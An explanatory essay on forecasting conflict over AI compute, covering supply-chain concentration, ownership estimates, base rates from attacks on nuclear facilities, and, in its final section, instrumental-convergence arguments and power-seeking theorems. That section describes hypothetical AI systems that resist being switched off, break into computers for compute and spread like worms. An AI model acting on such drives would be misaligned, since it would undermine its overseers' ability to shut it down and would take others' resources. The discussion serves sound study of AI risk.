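# Forecasts of conflict over control of AI compute, and how to judge them

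## What compute is, who might fight over it, and what kinds of claim are made

Compute is the chips, data centres and power supply that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments now restrict its export, subsidise it at home and bargain over it abroad. Some writers predict that states, companies, small groups or AI systems themselves will fight over it. In these predictions, "fight" can mean anything from refusing an export licence to launching an air strike. One question near the violent end of that range, which we can call the sabotage question, is whether a state will attack another state's AI data centre by a set date, mainly to slow the other state's AI development. To answer that question, or to decide how far to believe someone else's answer, readers need to know what the hardware is and who holds it. It also helps to know whether the other person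 was making a forecast.

### From chip to data centre

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms (the procedures by which a system learns from data) and compute. Developers typically train a model on tens of thousands of advanced chips running together, but a single copy of the finished model needs only a small amount of hardware to run. Anyone who wants to stop a finished model may therefore face a great many small targets, instead of the few large ones they would face in stopping a training run.

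The chips come from a long supply chain with few companies at each step. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them but fabricates none. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced circuits, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins processor and memory in one package, a once-routine finishing step that now helps determine how many usable chips are produced. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report lists the outside firms it relies on for fabrication, memory and assembly.

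How narrow is narrow? Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. It squares each supplier's share of the market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A single supplier with the whole market gives 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. American authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

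| Step | Leading supplier or country | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | top three firms | 63% together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerator chips | top firm | 86% | no index |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | no index |

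These figures come from a single-author preprint, and the Taiwan figure dates from a 2021 source, so the second digits are not very reliable. The general picture does not depend on them, because *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists the same firms at the same steps.

Akimitsu also explains why a price rise is less dangerous than a cutoff. When an input's price goes up, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to that input's share of the cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, for example, doubling its price would make the chip only 0.1 per cent more expensive. But if the gallium stopped arriving, the chip couldn't be made at all. Someone who wants to use the supply chain as a weapon would therefore withhold an input like this rather than raise its price.

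Finished chips need a building and a lot of electricity. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7 to 12 per cent for 2028. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008.

### Who holds it and what they spend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch adds different chips together by converting them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip. A Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

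OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. An attack on "OpenAI's data centre" might well destroy the property of Oracle or Microsoft. In December 2025, OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The ranges are so wide that OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily change places.

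*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 per cent in the European Union. China's share depends on how compute is measured. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI, China has 11.5 per cent of world capacity by electrical power but about 5 per cent by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Both figures draw on the data behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which exclude smuggled chips and count a company as Chinese if it is based in China, whoever owns it. Writers can make China look closer or further behind by choosing which figure to quote.

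Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies' own guidance for the full year adds up to $720–740 billion, though some of this spending is not for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* includes Oracle and puts the latest quarter's total at $230.4 billion, which is $31.8 billion more than the five companies' operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. Forecasts of conflict that extend the spending curve to 2030 depend on such cuts not happening, and they usually don't mention this risk.

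### Why the hardware and not the ideas

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, and the same four make it easier to fight over. It is detectable because a large training site draws so much power that it is hard to hide. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of any kind exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, most crudely by disconnecting the power. Officials can count it, and it comes from very few suppliers.

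A chip can do only so much work at a time, and capacity that one user is using isn't available to another. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied. Once somebody has downloaded a research paper, deleting the original doesn't remove their copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model with roughly the performance of OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 came out. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, takes this as a sign of how hard it is to stop know-how from spreading.

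Compute is also slow to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and about 22 in the United Arab Emirates. They put most other countries they studied at two to three years. An owner who already had permits and a grid connection could presumably rebuild faster, if replacement chips were available. Chip plants are even harder to replace. *How to Catch a GPU* rules out secret factories for frontier AI chips at present because such plants are too large and complex to build covertly.

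Compute is easier to deny to a rival than to capture. Hackers who break into a cluster can use it only until the operators notice and remove them, as Sastry and colleagues observe, whereas a thief who copies a trained model keeps the copy. An army could destroy a foreign data centre much more easily than it could occupy and run one, because it would then have to hold the ground, keep the electricity on and find spare parts.

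A serious argument on the other side is that hardware matters less each year. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. If that trend held for two years, a state cut off from new chips could then reach today's level with an eighth of today's hardware. Egan answers that the most advanced systems keep needing more compute, even as matching older ones takes less. If she is right, denying chips works against a state that is trying to lead but works poorly against one that is content to follow two years behind. The motive for sabotage would therefore depend on which kind of state the attacker feared.

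### The contestants and what they can do

Four kinds of actor might compete for compute. States have the widest choice of means, because they make the law and command armed forces. Companies own most of the hardware, and they can outbid one another, ration capacity or refuse a customer. A small group inside a state, such as a faction in the government, the army or a company's leadership, might try to use compute against its domestic rivals. It would not need to own chips if it had authority over the people who run them. The fourth kind is AI systems. Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that future models will pursue goals nobody intended and spread across networks like a computer worm. Such models would have to take other people's compute to run.

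The mildest forms of contest over compute are already routine. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to its adversaries since 2022, and China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023. Countries also compete by buying chips. Egan describes a 2025 agreement for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that private suppliers can set licence terms or refuse to serve a whole country, though no government or firm in the chain is self-sufficient and most have something to lose from a general cut-off. The more severe forms begin with smuggling, followed by the theft of chips or trained models, cyberattacks that disrupt a site, and finally physical attack on a data centre, its power supply or a chip plant.

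The prediction that "states will fight over compute" is already true if export rules count as fighting. It is a far stronger claim if fighting means only a physical attack by one state on another to slow AI development. Two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree, one calling the prediction certain and the other very unlikely, because they have different events in mind.

### Forecast, scenario, warning, threat, proposal

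People also mean different things when they make the claim. The five sentences below are about Northfield, an invented data centre that belongs to State B and worries its rival, State A. The probability in the first sentence is also invented.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 3 per cent chance that State A will attack Northfield before the end of 2030." |
| Scenario | "In March 2029 State A's spies learn what Northfield is training, and in June its power supply fails in an explosion." |
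| Warning | "If State B keeps expanding Northfield in secret, State A may end up attacking it." |
| Threat | "If you begin that training run at Northfield, we will put the site out of action." |
| Proposal | "Both states should admit inspectors to their largest data centres, starting with Northfield." |

A newspaper could report any of the first four under the headline "State A to attack Northfield". They differ in epistemic status, which covers what kind of claim a statement is, what supports it and how confident one may be in it. Akimitsu labels every figure this way. "Measured" means an official count, such as China's share of gallium. "Derived" means a calculation from measured parts, "modelled" means an estimate with stated assumptions, and "proxy" means a stand-in, such as cloud revenue in place of installed machines. Writers on future conflict rarely label their claims, so readers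 have to work out the status for themselves.

To judge a forecast, a reader needs the event, the date, the probability and the reasons for it, and the forecaster's past record. "State A will move against Northfield sooner or later" has no date, so nothing that happens could show it to be wrong.

A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go, with no probability attached. Readers can ask whether each step would plausibly follow from the one before and which step the ending depends on. Extra detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as described. Some scenarios also include forecasts that anyone will be able to check. Europe 2031, for example, projects that world AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. An accurate capacity forecast would not show that the rest of the scenario is likely.

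Warnings are conditional, and they can be sensible even if what they describe is improbable, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Judging a warning means asking how likely the condition is and how it would lead to harm. If no conflict occurs, that is only weak evidence against the warning, because people may have acted on it.

A threat comes from a party that has some control over the outcome and usually hopes not to have to act. Judging a threat therefore means asking who is making it, whether they have the means to carry it out, and whether they would still want to when the time came. Forecasters can use threats as evidence, but State A's threat against Northfield does not establish how likely the attack is. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the claim that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and that this threat deters such bids. It is a forecast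 about threats, but readers easily mistake it for a threat or a recommendation.

Proposals are normative claims about what should be done, while forecasts and warnings are descriptive claims about what is or will be the case. Most proposals still rest on descriptive claims, which need to be checked separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would have states monitor AI chip production. It assumes that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, with an acknowledged exception for China's emerging domestic chip industry. A reader can accept that assumption and still think the treaty is a bad idea, or like the treaty but doubt that monitoring would work.

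Texts mix these kinds of claim, often within a page. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues first estimate where the world's compute is, then warn that authoritarian states with a lead in AI would use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad, and finally propose a coalition of democracies. The warning would need its own evidence even if the estimate were accurate.

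## Turning the claim into a question and finding a base rate

Scoring a forecast means comparing its probability with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10 per cent forecast would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better. Nobody can score "compute will be contested" this way, because it gives no probability or date, and it may already be true if export controls count as a contest.

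### From a slogan to a question

Adding the missing terms one at a time fixes the sentence. "States will contest compute" names an actor, so a bidding war between two cloud companies no longer counts, but a state's refusal to grant an export licence still does. "A state will attack compute" excludes that refusal but leaves open whether sinking a ship full of chips counts. Naming a target gives "A state will attack another state's AI data centre", which still includes a missile that hits a data centre in an ordinary war. Adding a motive and a date gives "A state will attack another state's AI data centre before 2032, mainly to slow the other state's AI development." Phrased as a question, with someone named to decide the answer, this becomes the sabotage question.

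Each term also needs a rule for awkward cases. Attacks on nuclear facilities are a good source of examples, because states have bombed and sabotaged such sites since the Second World War.

It can be hard to identify who carried out an attack. In 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium, and The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iranian politics, still describes it only as "allegedly" American and Israeli work. Some attackers aren't states. Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, mentions an Iranian hacking group that stole information from Iran's own atomic energy organisation in 2022. A workable rule is to count an attack only if the attacking government admits it or a panel named in advance finds that government very probably responsible, and not on the victim's accusation alone.

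The sabotage question needs a threshold for what counts as an attack, because attacks often fail. Political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several failures. British commandos failed in their 1942 raid on a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. Iranian jets did only minor damage to Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991 came nowhere near it. The question can count physical attacks that fail if the base rate counts them too. Cyberattacks need a higher threshold, because large companies face attempted intrusions all the time. The question could count a cyberattack only if it stops most of the site's computing for a week.

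A minimum size of 100 megawatts would exclude small server rooms from the targets that count. A target's location is easier to establish than its ownership. A site in the United Arab Emirates may belong to one American company and run another company's models, but under a rule based on location it would count as a target in the Emirates.

Sources can disagree even about the date of an event. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* dates the American strike on Iran's Fordow plant to 21 June 2025, while L'Orient Today (2025) gives 22 June. When the bombs fell, it was the evening of the 21st in Washington but already the 22nd in Iran. If a question closes at midnight, it should therefore specify a time zone. It should also specify who will decide the answer, what evidence they may use and the last day they will accept new evidence.

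### Why motive is the hardest term

Governments attack for several reasons at once. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power reactor repeatedly from 1984, and Fuhrmann places those raids within a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi uranium enrichment plant. The strike set back Iraq's enrichment work, but the Americans meant it as punishment for Iraq's failure to cooperate fully with inspectors. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq with the declared aim of degrading its weapons of mass destruction, yet they appear to have targeted only one site relevant to its nuclear programme. A judge deciding whether any of these attacks was "mainly" about slowing a nuclear programme would have to rank the purposes of a foreign government whose own members may have disagreed about them.

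A public statement is useful evidence, but it may be self-serving. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs. Castelli (2025), in *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint*, points out that inspectors had found Iraq in compliance with its safeguards agreement, which weakened the claim that a bomb was imminent. Better evidence can come late or disappear. Israel bombed Syria's al Kibar reactor in 2007, and George W. Bush later revealed in his memoir that Israel's prime minister had first asked him to bomb it. Syria bulldozed what remained of the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

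There are two reasonable ways to handle this:

- The documented-motive wording: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will a state attack an AI data centre on another state's territory, and will that government's public statements, or official documents released by the end of 2032, show that its main purpose was to slow AI development?"
- The any-attack wording: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will a state attack an AI data centre on another state's territory, for any reason?"

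Requiring a documented motive biases the question towards "no", because a government that secretly sabotages a rival has good reason to keep quiet about it. Counting any attack biases it towards "yes", because a war over territory could then resolve the question even if nobody had thought about AI. Forecasters need to know which of these questions they are answering if they want to use the 2026 attacks on data centres, which a later section describes.

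Asking about both wordings is more informative than arguing over the word "mainly". Every event that satisfies the documented-motive wording also satisfies the any-attack wording, so the documented-motive probability can't be higher. If the documents are truthful, the probability of an attack that really was meant to slow AI lies between the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives 2 per cent to the documented-motive wording and 15 per cent to the any-attack wording. The 13-point difference covers attacks made for other reasons and attacks whose motive never becomes public.

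### What people mean by "unlikely"

The answer should be as precise as the question, but most words for probability are much vaguer than their users suppose. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent gives the classic account in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate. Their odds ranged from 20 to 80 to 80 to 20, so they had agreed on the wording while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

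Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a chart. Their first version attached odds to eleven phrases, but they abandoned it because their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Their second started from the numbers and had only five bands. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. He never got the chart printed in the estimates, but American intelligence agencies now have something similar. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, gives analysts seven bands.

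| ODNI's terms | ODNI's range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | none | none |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | probably not | 20–40% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | chances about even | 40–60% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | probable | 63–87% |
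| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | none | none |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 87–99% |

The two scales don't match. Kent treated "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", so it meant at least 87 per cent, but ODNI uses it for probabilities as low as 80 per cent. More important for the sabotage question, "almost no chance" covers both 1 per cent and 5 per cent. A number is better than a phrase for rare events, because someone deciding how much to spend on protecting a data centre would want to know whether the risk is 1 per cent or five times that.

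ODNI also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the estimate, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. ODNI bars analysts from stating the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An answer to the sabotage question, with an illustrative figure, might therefore read: "The probability is about 4 per cent. Confidence in this figure is low, because the closest past cases concern nuclear facilities." A forecaster with better evidence might have much more confidence in the same 4 per cent.

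A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, complains that the scale is cumbersome, that analysts rarely use it, and that customers usually don't care whether something is "likely" or "very likely". That may be true of a quick phone call, but it is less persuasive for a five-year forecast, because the forecaster has plenty of time to choose a number and someone may eventually check it. ODNI also wants precise language so that others can assess whether the analyst was right.

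Kent made an exception for important events whose odds analysts had no evidence to estimate. He wanted them to call these events "possible", with no adjective. One of his examples was whether a foreign government would lengthen a runway, when that government might not have decided yet. The sabotage question is similar, because the leaders who would order the attack may never have considered it. But planners can't use "possible" to compare this danger with others. A base rate gives them at least a starting number, which they can adjust as evidence comes in.

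### Attacks on nuclear facilities

A base rate needs a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable. Nuclear facilities are an obvious choice for the sabotage question. Like large AI data centres, they are expensive, take years to build and may give their owner an advantage that rivals fear.

The main study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked other states' nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In a later survey, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons. The table lists the main episodes he describes, followed by the 2025 attacks on Iran.

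| Year | Attacker | Target | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942, 1943, 1944 | Britain and its allies | heavy-water production, Norway | Second World War |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | no war under way between them |
| 1984 and later | Iraq | Bushehr reactor, Iran | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1991 | United States | many sites, Iraq | Gulf War |
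| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona plant, Israel | Gulf War |
| 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | dispute over inspections |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | a plant with centrifuge-related tools, Iraq | short bombing campaign |
| 2007 | Israel | al Kibar reactor, Syria | no war under way between them |
| 2025 | Israel and United States | Fordow, Natanz, Isfahan and others, Iran | twelve-day war that Israel began |

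Most of these attacks took place in wars that had already started. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. It leaves out the attacks of 1993 and 1998, when the United States and Iraq weren't fighting a full-scale war but weren't fully at peace. A looser definition of peacetime would include those attacks and double the count to four.

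Fuhrmann also describes attacks that governments planned or seriously discussed but didn't carry out. The Kennedy administration considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China, and even using tactical nuclear weapons, to stop China from getting the bomb. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called off the raid at the last minute. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk war with North Korea over its nuclear programme, until a diplomatic deal ended the crisis.

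From 1945 through 2025, these histories contain nine pairs of attacker and target in which an attack happened and about nine in which one was seriously considered but not carried out. Probably fewer than half of all serious plans lead to an attack, because air raids are hard to hide, while a government can discuss a raid, drop the idea and keep the episode secret.

Entries can also move from one list to the other. In January 2012, when Iran was still a case of an attack considered but not made, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged that an attack was less likely than media coverage often implied. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, and Iran had spread its programme over many sites, so a raid was unlikely to achieve much. The attack came thirteen years later. We can't tell whether their forecast was good, because they gave neither a probability nor a date. A forecast of 10 per cent would have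 scored well over five years but badly over fifteen.

According to FORRT's database of replication studies, Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the original data and code for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* and reproduced the estimated effect of past violent conflict on attacks. This confirms the arithmetic behind that estimate, but it doesn't show that the list of cases is complete, and a base rate depends on that list.

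### From a count to a five-year probability

The simplest method treats each calendar year as one trial, in which an attack either happens or doesn't. Adding 2025 to the years of Fuhrmann and Kreps's two peacetime strikes gives three years with an attack out of the 85 from 1941 to 2025.

Yearly rate = 3 ÷ 85 ≈ 3.5 per cent

Probability of five years without an attack = (82 ÷ 85)⁵ ≈ 0.836

Probability of at least one attack in five years = 1 − 0.836 ≈ 16 per cent

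Multiplying the yearly rate by five would give nearly 18 per cent, which is slightly too high because a five-year period with attacks in two different years would count twice. The year 2025 may not belong in the class, since the Israeli strikes opened a war rather than standing alone. Without it, the five-year probability drops to 11 per cent.

If wartime attacks also count, at least 11 of the 85 years had one. The same calculation gives a yearly rate of 13 per cent and a five-year probability of 50 per cent.

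The formula assumes that every year carries the same risk and that one year's events don't affect the next, but neither is true here. The table has no attacks between 1944 and 1980. Attacks then occurred in six different years up to 1998, and Iraq was the attacker or the target in all six, so they are closer to a single series of connected events than to six independent cases. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the next five years will be more like the 1950s or the 1980s, because an average of the two would be too high for a period like the first and too low for one like the second.

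Counting covert action raises the rate further. Horschig broadens the class to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, and describes a campaign against Iran that Israel has allegedly carried on since 2007. Horschig (2024) later built a dataset of such attacks from 1942 to 2023, in which killings are the most common method and the overall trend is upwards. The incidents she describes add 2010, 2012, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 to the list, making 17 years out of 85, or 20 per cent a year and 67 per cent over five years. The rate also depends heavily on the starting date. If the count starts in 2007, eight of the 19 years to 2025 had an attack, and the five-year probability is 93 per cent. But that window begins when the alleged campaign did, so it was bound to give a high rate.

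The probability falls sharply if the target must have nuclear weapons. This restriction matters because the United States and China, the most obvious rivals over AI, are both nuclear powers. Fuhrmann describes only one attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, the Iraqi missiles fired at Dimona. One year with an attack in the 67 years from 1945 to 2011 gives a five-year probability of 7 per cent, and that attack came during a war. In a working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) challenge the view that fear of retaliation deters attackers. In their later article, however, they describe the question as one about attacks on states without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation would be less severe.

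### Wars between rising and ruling powers

Some people start with the rivalry between the United States and China instead of the kind of target. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He calls this Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens' rise and Sparta's fear of it. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 such rivalries over five hundred years, and 12 ended in war.

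Twelve out of 16 is 75 per cent, but that is a rate per rivalry, and rivalries can last for decades. To compare it with the other base rates, we need to assume how long a rivalry lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that it lasts 50 years and the risk of war is the same every year. The chance of getting through five years without war is then 0.25 raised to the power of 5/50, or about 0.87, so the five-year probability of war is 13 per cent. If the rivalry lasts 25 years instead, that probability nearly doubles, to 24 per cent.

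Critics object more to how Allison chose the cases. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania finds three connected problems: unclear definitions, selection bias and omitted variables. Without clear definitions of a "major" power or a threat to "displace" one, the person compiling the list has a lot of freedom to choose cases. Rivalries that led to war are also easier to remember than ones that faded away. If the list had missed four peaceful cases, the rate would fall from 75 to 60 per cent. The omitted variables are other causes of war, such as a territorial dispute, that might explain the outcome whether or not one side was rising.

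The complaint that 16 cases are too few is fair, though Allison lists it in an appendix entitled "Seven Straw Men". Even if the 16 were a random sample of all such rivalries, a 95 per cent interval for the true rate would run from roughly 50 to 90 per cent. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes the project as still assembling its measures of national power, which are needed to decide which states were rising. Allison does not present the project as a forecast, either. It is a warning, since the book's purpose, according to the Belfer Center's *Destined for War*, is to prevent the future it describes.

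A war between great powers is also a different event from the sabotage in the question. The two sides could fight at sea and leave each other's data centres alone, or one could sabotage a data centre without starting a war. Allison's figure is therefore more relevant to the wording that counts any attack than to the wording that requires a documented motive.

### How far the answer moves

| Reference class | Cases | Five-year probability |
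|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities in a nuclear-armed state, 1945–2011 | 1 year in 67 | 7% |
| War between a rising and a ruling power, if rivalries last 50 years | 12 rivalries in 16 | 13% |
| Nuclear facilities, outside an existing war, 1941–2025 | 3 years in 85 | 16% |
| Nuclear facilities, wartime included, 1941–2025 | at least 11 years in 85 | 50% |
| The same, with alleged covert acts | at least 17 years in 85 | 67% |
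| The same, counted only from 2007 | at least 8 years in 19 | 93% |

A forecaster could report 93 per cent to frighten people or 7 per cent to reassure them, with correct arithmetic either way. The best protection is to choose a reference class that matches the wording of the question before calculating the number. If the question requires a documented motive, strikes outside an existing war are probably the closest match, because a state that attacks in peacetime usually has to explain itself. If the question counts any attack, it makes more sense to include wartime attacks.

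All the nuclear classes have a fault similar to Allison's, because they come from a technology that we already know states have attacked. A fairer class would include every technology that seemed likely to give one state a large advantage over its rivals, including those that worried the rivals but that they did not attack. Such a list would be hard to compile, because cases in which no government considered an attack leave little record, but it would almost certainly give a lower rate.

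One way to allow for this is to treat 16 per cent as the probability of an attack if governments fear AI data centres as much as they have feared nuclear programmes, and then estimate how likely they are to be that afraid. Suppose the chance is one in four, and that the probability of an attack for this purpose is otherwise close enough to zero to ignore. The starting probability is then 0.25 × 16, or 4 per cent. Both assumptions are illustrative. If the chance were three in four, the same history would give 12 per cent.

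## Whether capable actors will seek control of compute

How much governments come to fear one another's data centres will depend partly on who wants compute and how badly. One proposed way to predict this without knowing much about the actor is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. More resources make almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable actor will probably try to get them, whatever its final goal. The thesis was developed with AI systems in mind, because nobody can take their goals for granted. States and companies are easier to predict in that respect, since we already know roughly what they want.

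### Why almost any goal calls for compute

Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He held that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His usual example is a robot that only wants to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he points out that the robot will play no more games once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. His *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the idea to compute. The robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms, so it will want more of them, and more money, which could lead it to break into computers or rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because an early mover can keep others from using the resources it takes.

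Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he also argued that a system of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal, such as counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi. We therefore can't assume that a very capable system will share the goals of wise people. But we may still be able to predict some of its intermediate aims, because they would improve its chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

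Compute is the resource most immediately available to an AI system, and more hardware could let the system run faster and for longer. Even a modest goal may not limit how much it uses. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them, then keeps using extra resources to check that there really are 32. It has no reason to stop unless the checking interferes with something else it cares about.

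Bostrom qualifies his instrumental convergence thesis in ways that matter a great deal for a contest over chips. His main case is a superintelligent system with no rivals. An agent that faces others of similar strength, or that can't get resources easily, may find that acquiring more isn't worth it. He also says the thesis predicts the means an agent will value, but not what it will do to get them.

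### The three-in-four result

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next move, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

A small example shows how the result works. Suppose an AI agent controls a cluster of chips. If it hands the cluster over, the agent sits idle for good. If it keeps the cluster, it can settle on one of three occupations: playing chess, designing drugs or forecasting the weather. That makes four outcomes, three of which need the cluster. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Idleness gets the 4 in six of them and one of the cluster's uses gets it in the other 18, so the best policy keeps the cluster in three-quarters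 of cases. The fraction is the same if we draw the four rewards independently from a single continuous distribution, because each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

Turner and colleagues count in a similar way. They shuffle the rewards among the states and ask which choice is best under more of the shuffles. Their theorem applies when one choice leaves open at least as much as the other, in the sense that the first set of possible futures contains a relabelled copy of the second. They also define power, as the average reward an agent could get from a state onwards if it always chose well:

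Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power should concern only the future. The average is over all the rewards the agent might have. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that settles into an outcome with reward r collects γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which adds up to γr ÷ (1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction at the front of the formula gives r. Power in the example is therefore the average reward of the best outcome still available. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is 3/4 for the agent that can pick the best of three outcomes and 1/2 for the one that has given up its cluster.

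Popular summaries of the theorem tend to omit its limits. It applies only when the choice is hard to undo. If the agent could hand over the cluster today and take it back tomorrow, handing it over would rule nothing out. Also, the move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be the best one. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first move is not more likely to be best, because seeking power can be a detour. Finally, the theorem does not show that keeping options open leads to gathering resources at other agents' expense, which Turner and colleagues offer as a conjecture.

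The result assumes perfect policies, which real systems don't follow. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes that assumption. It shows that similar tendencies hold for many ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect the system from one outcome to another.

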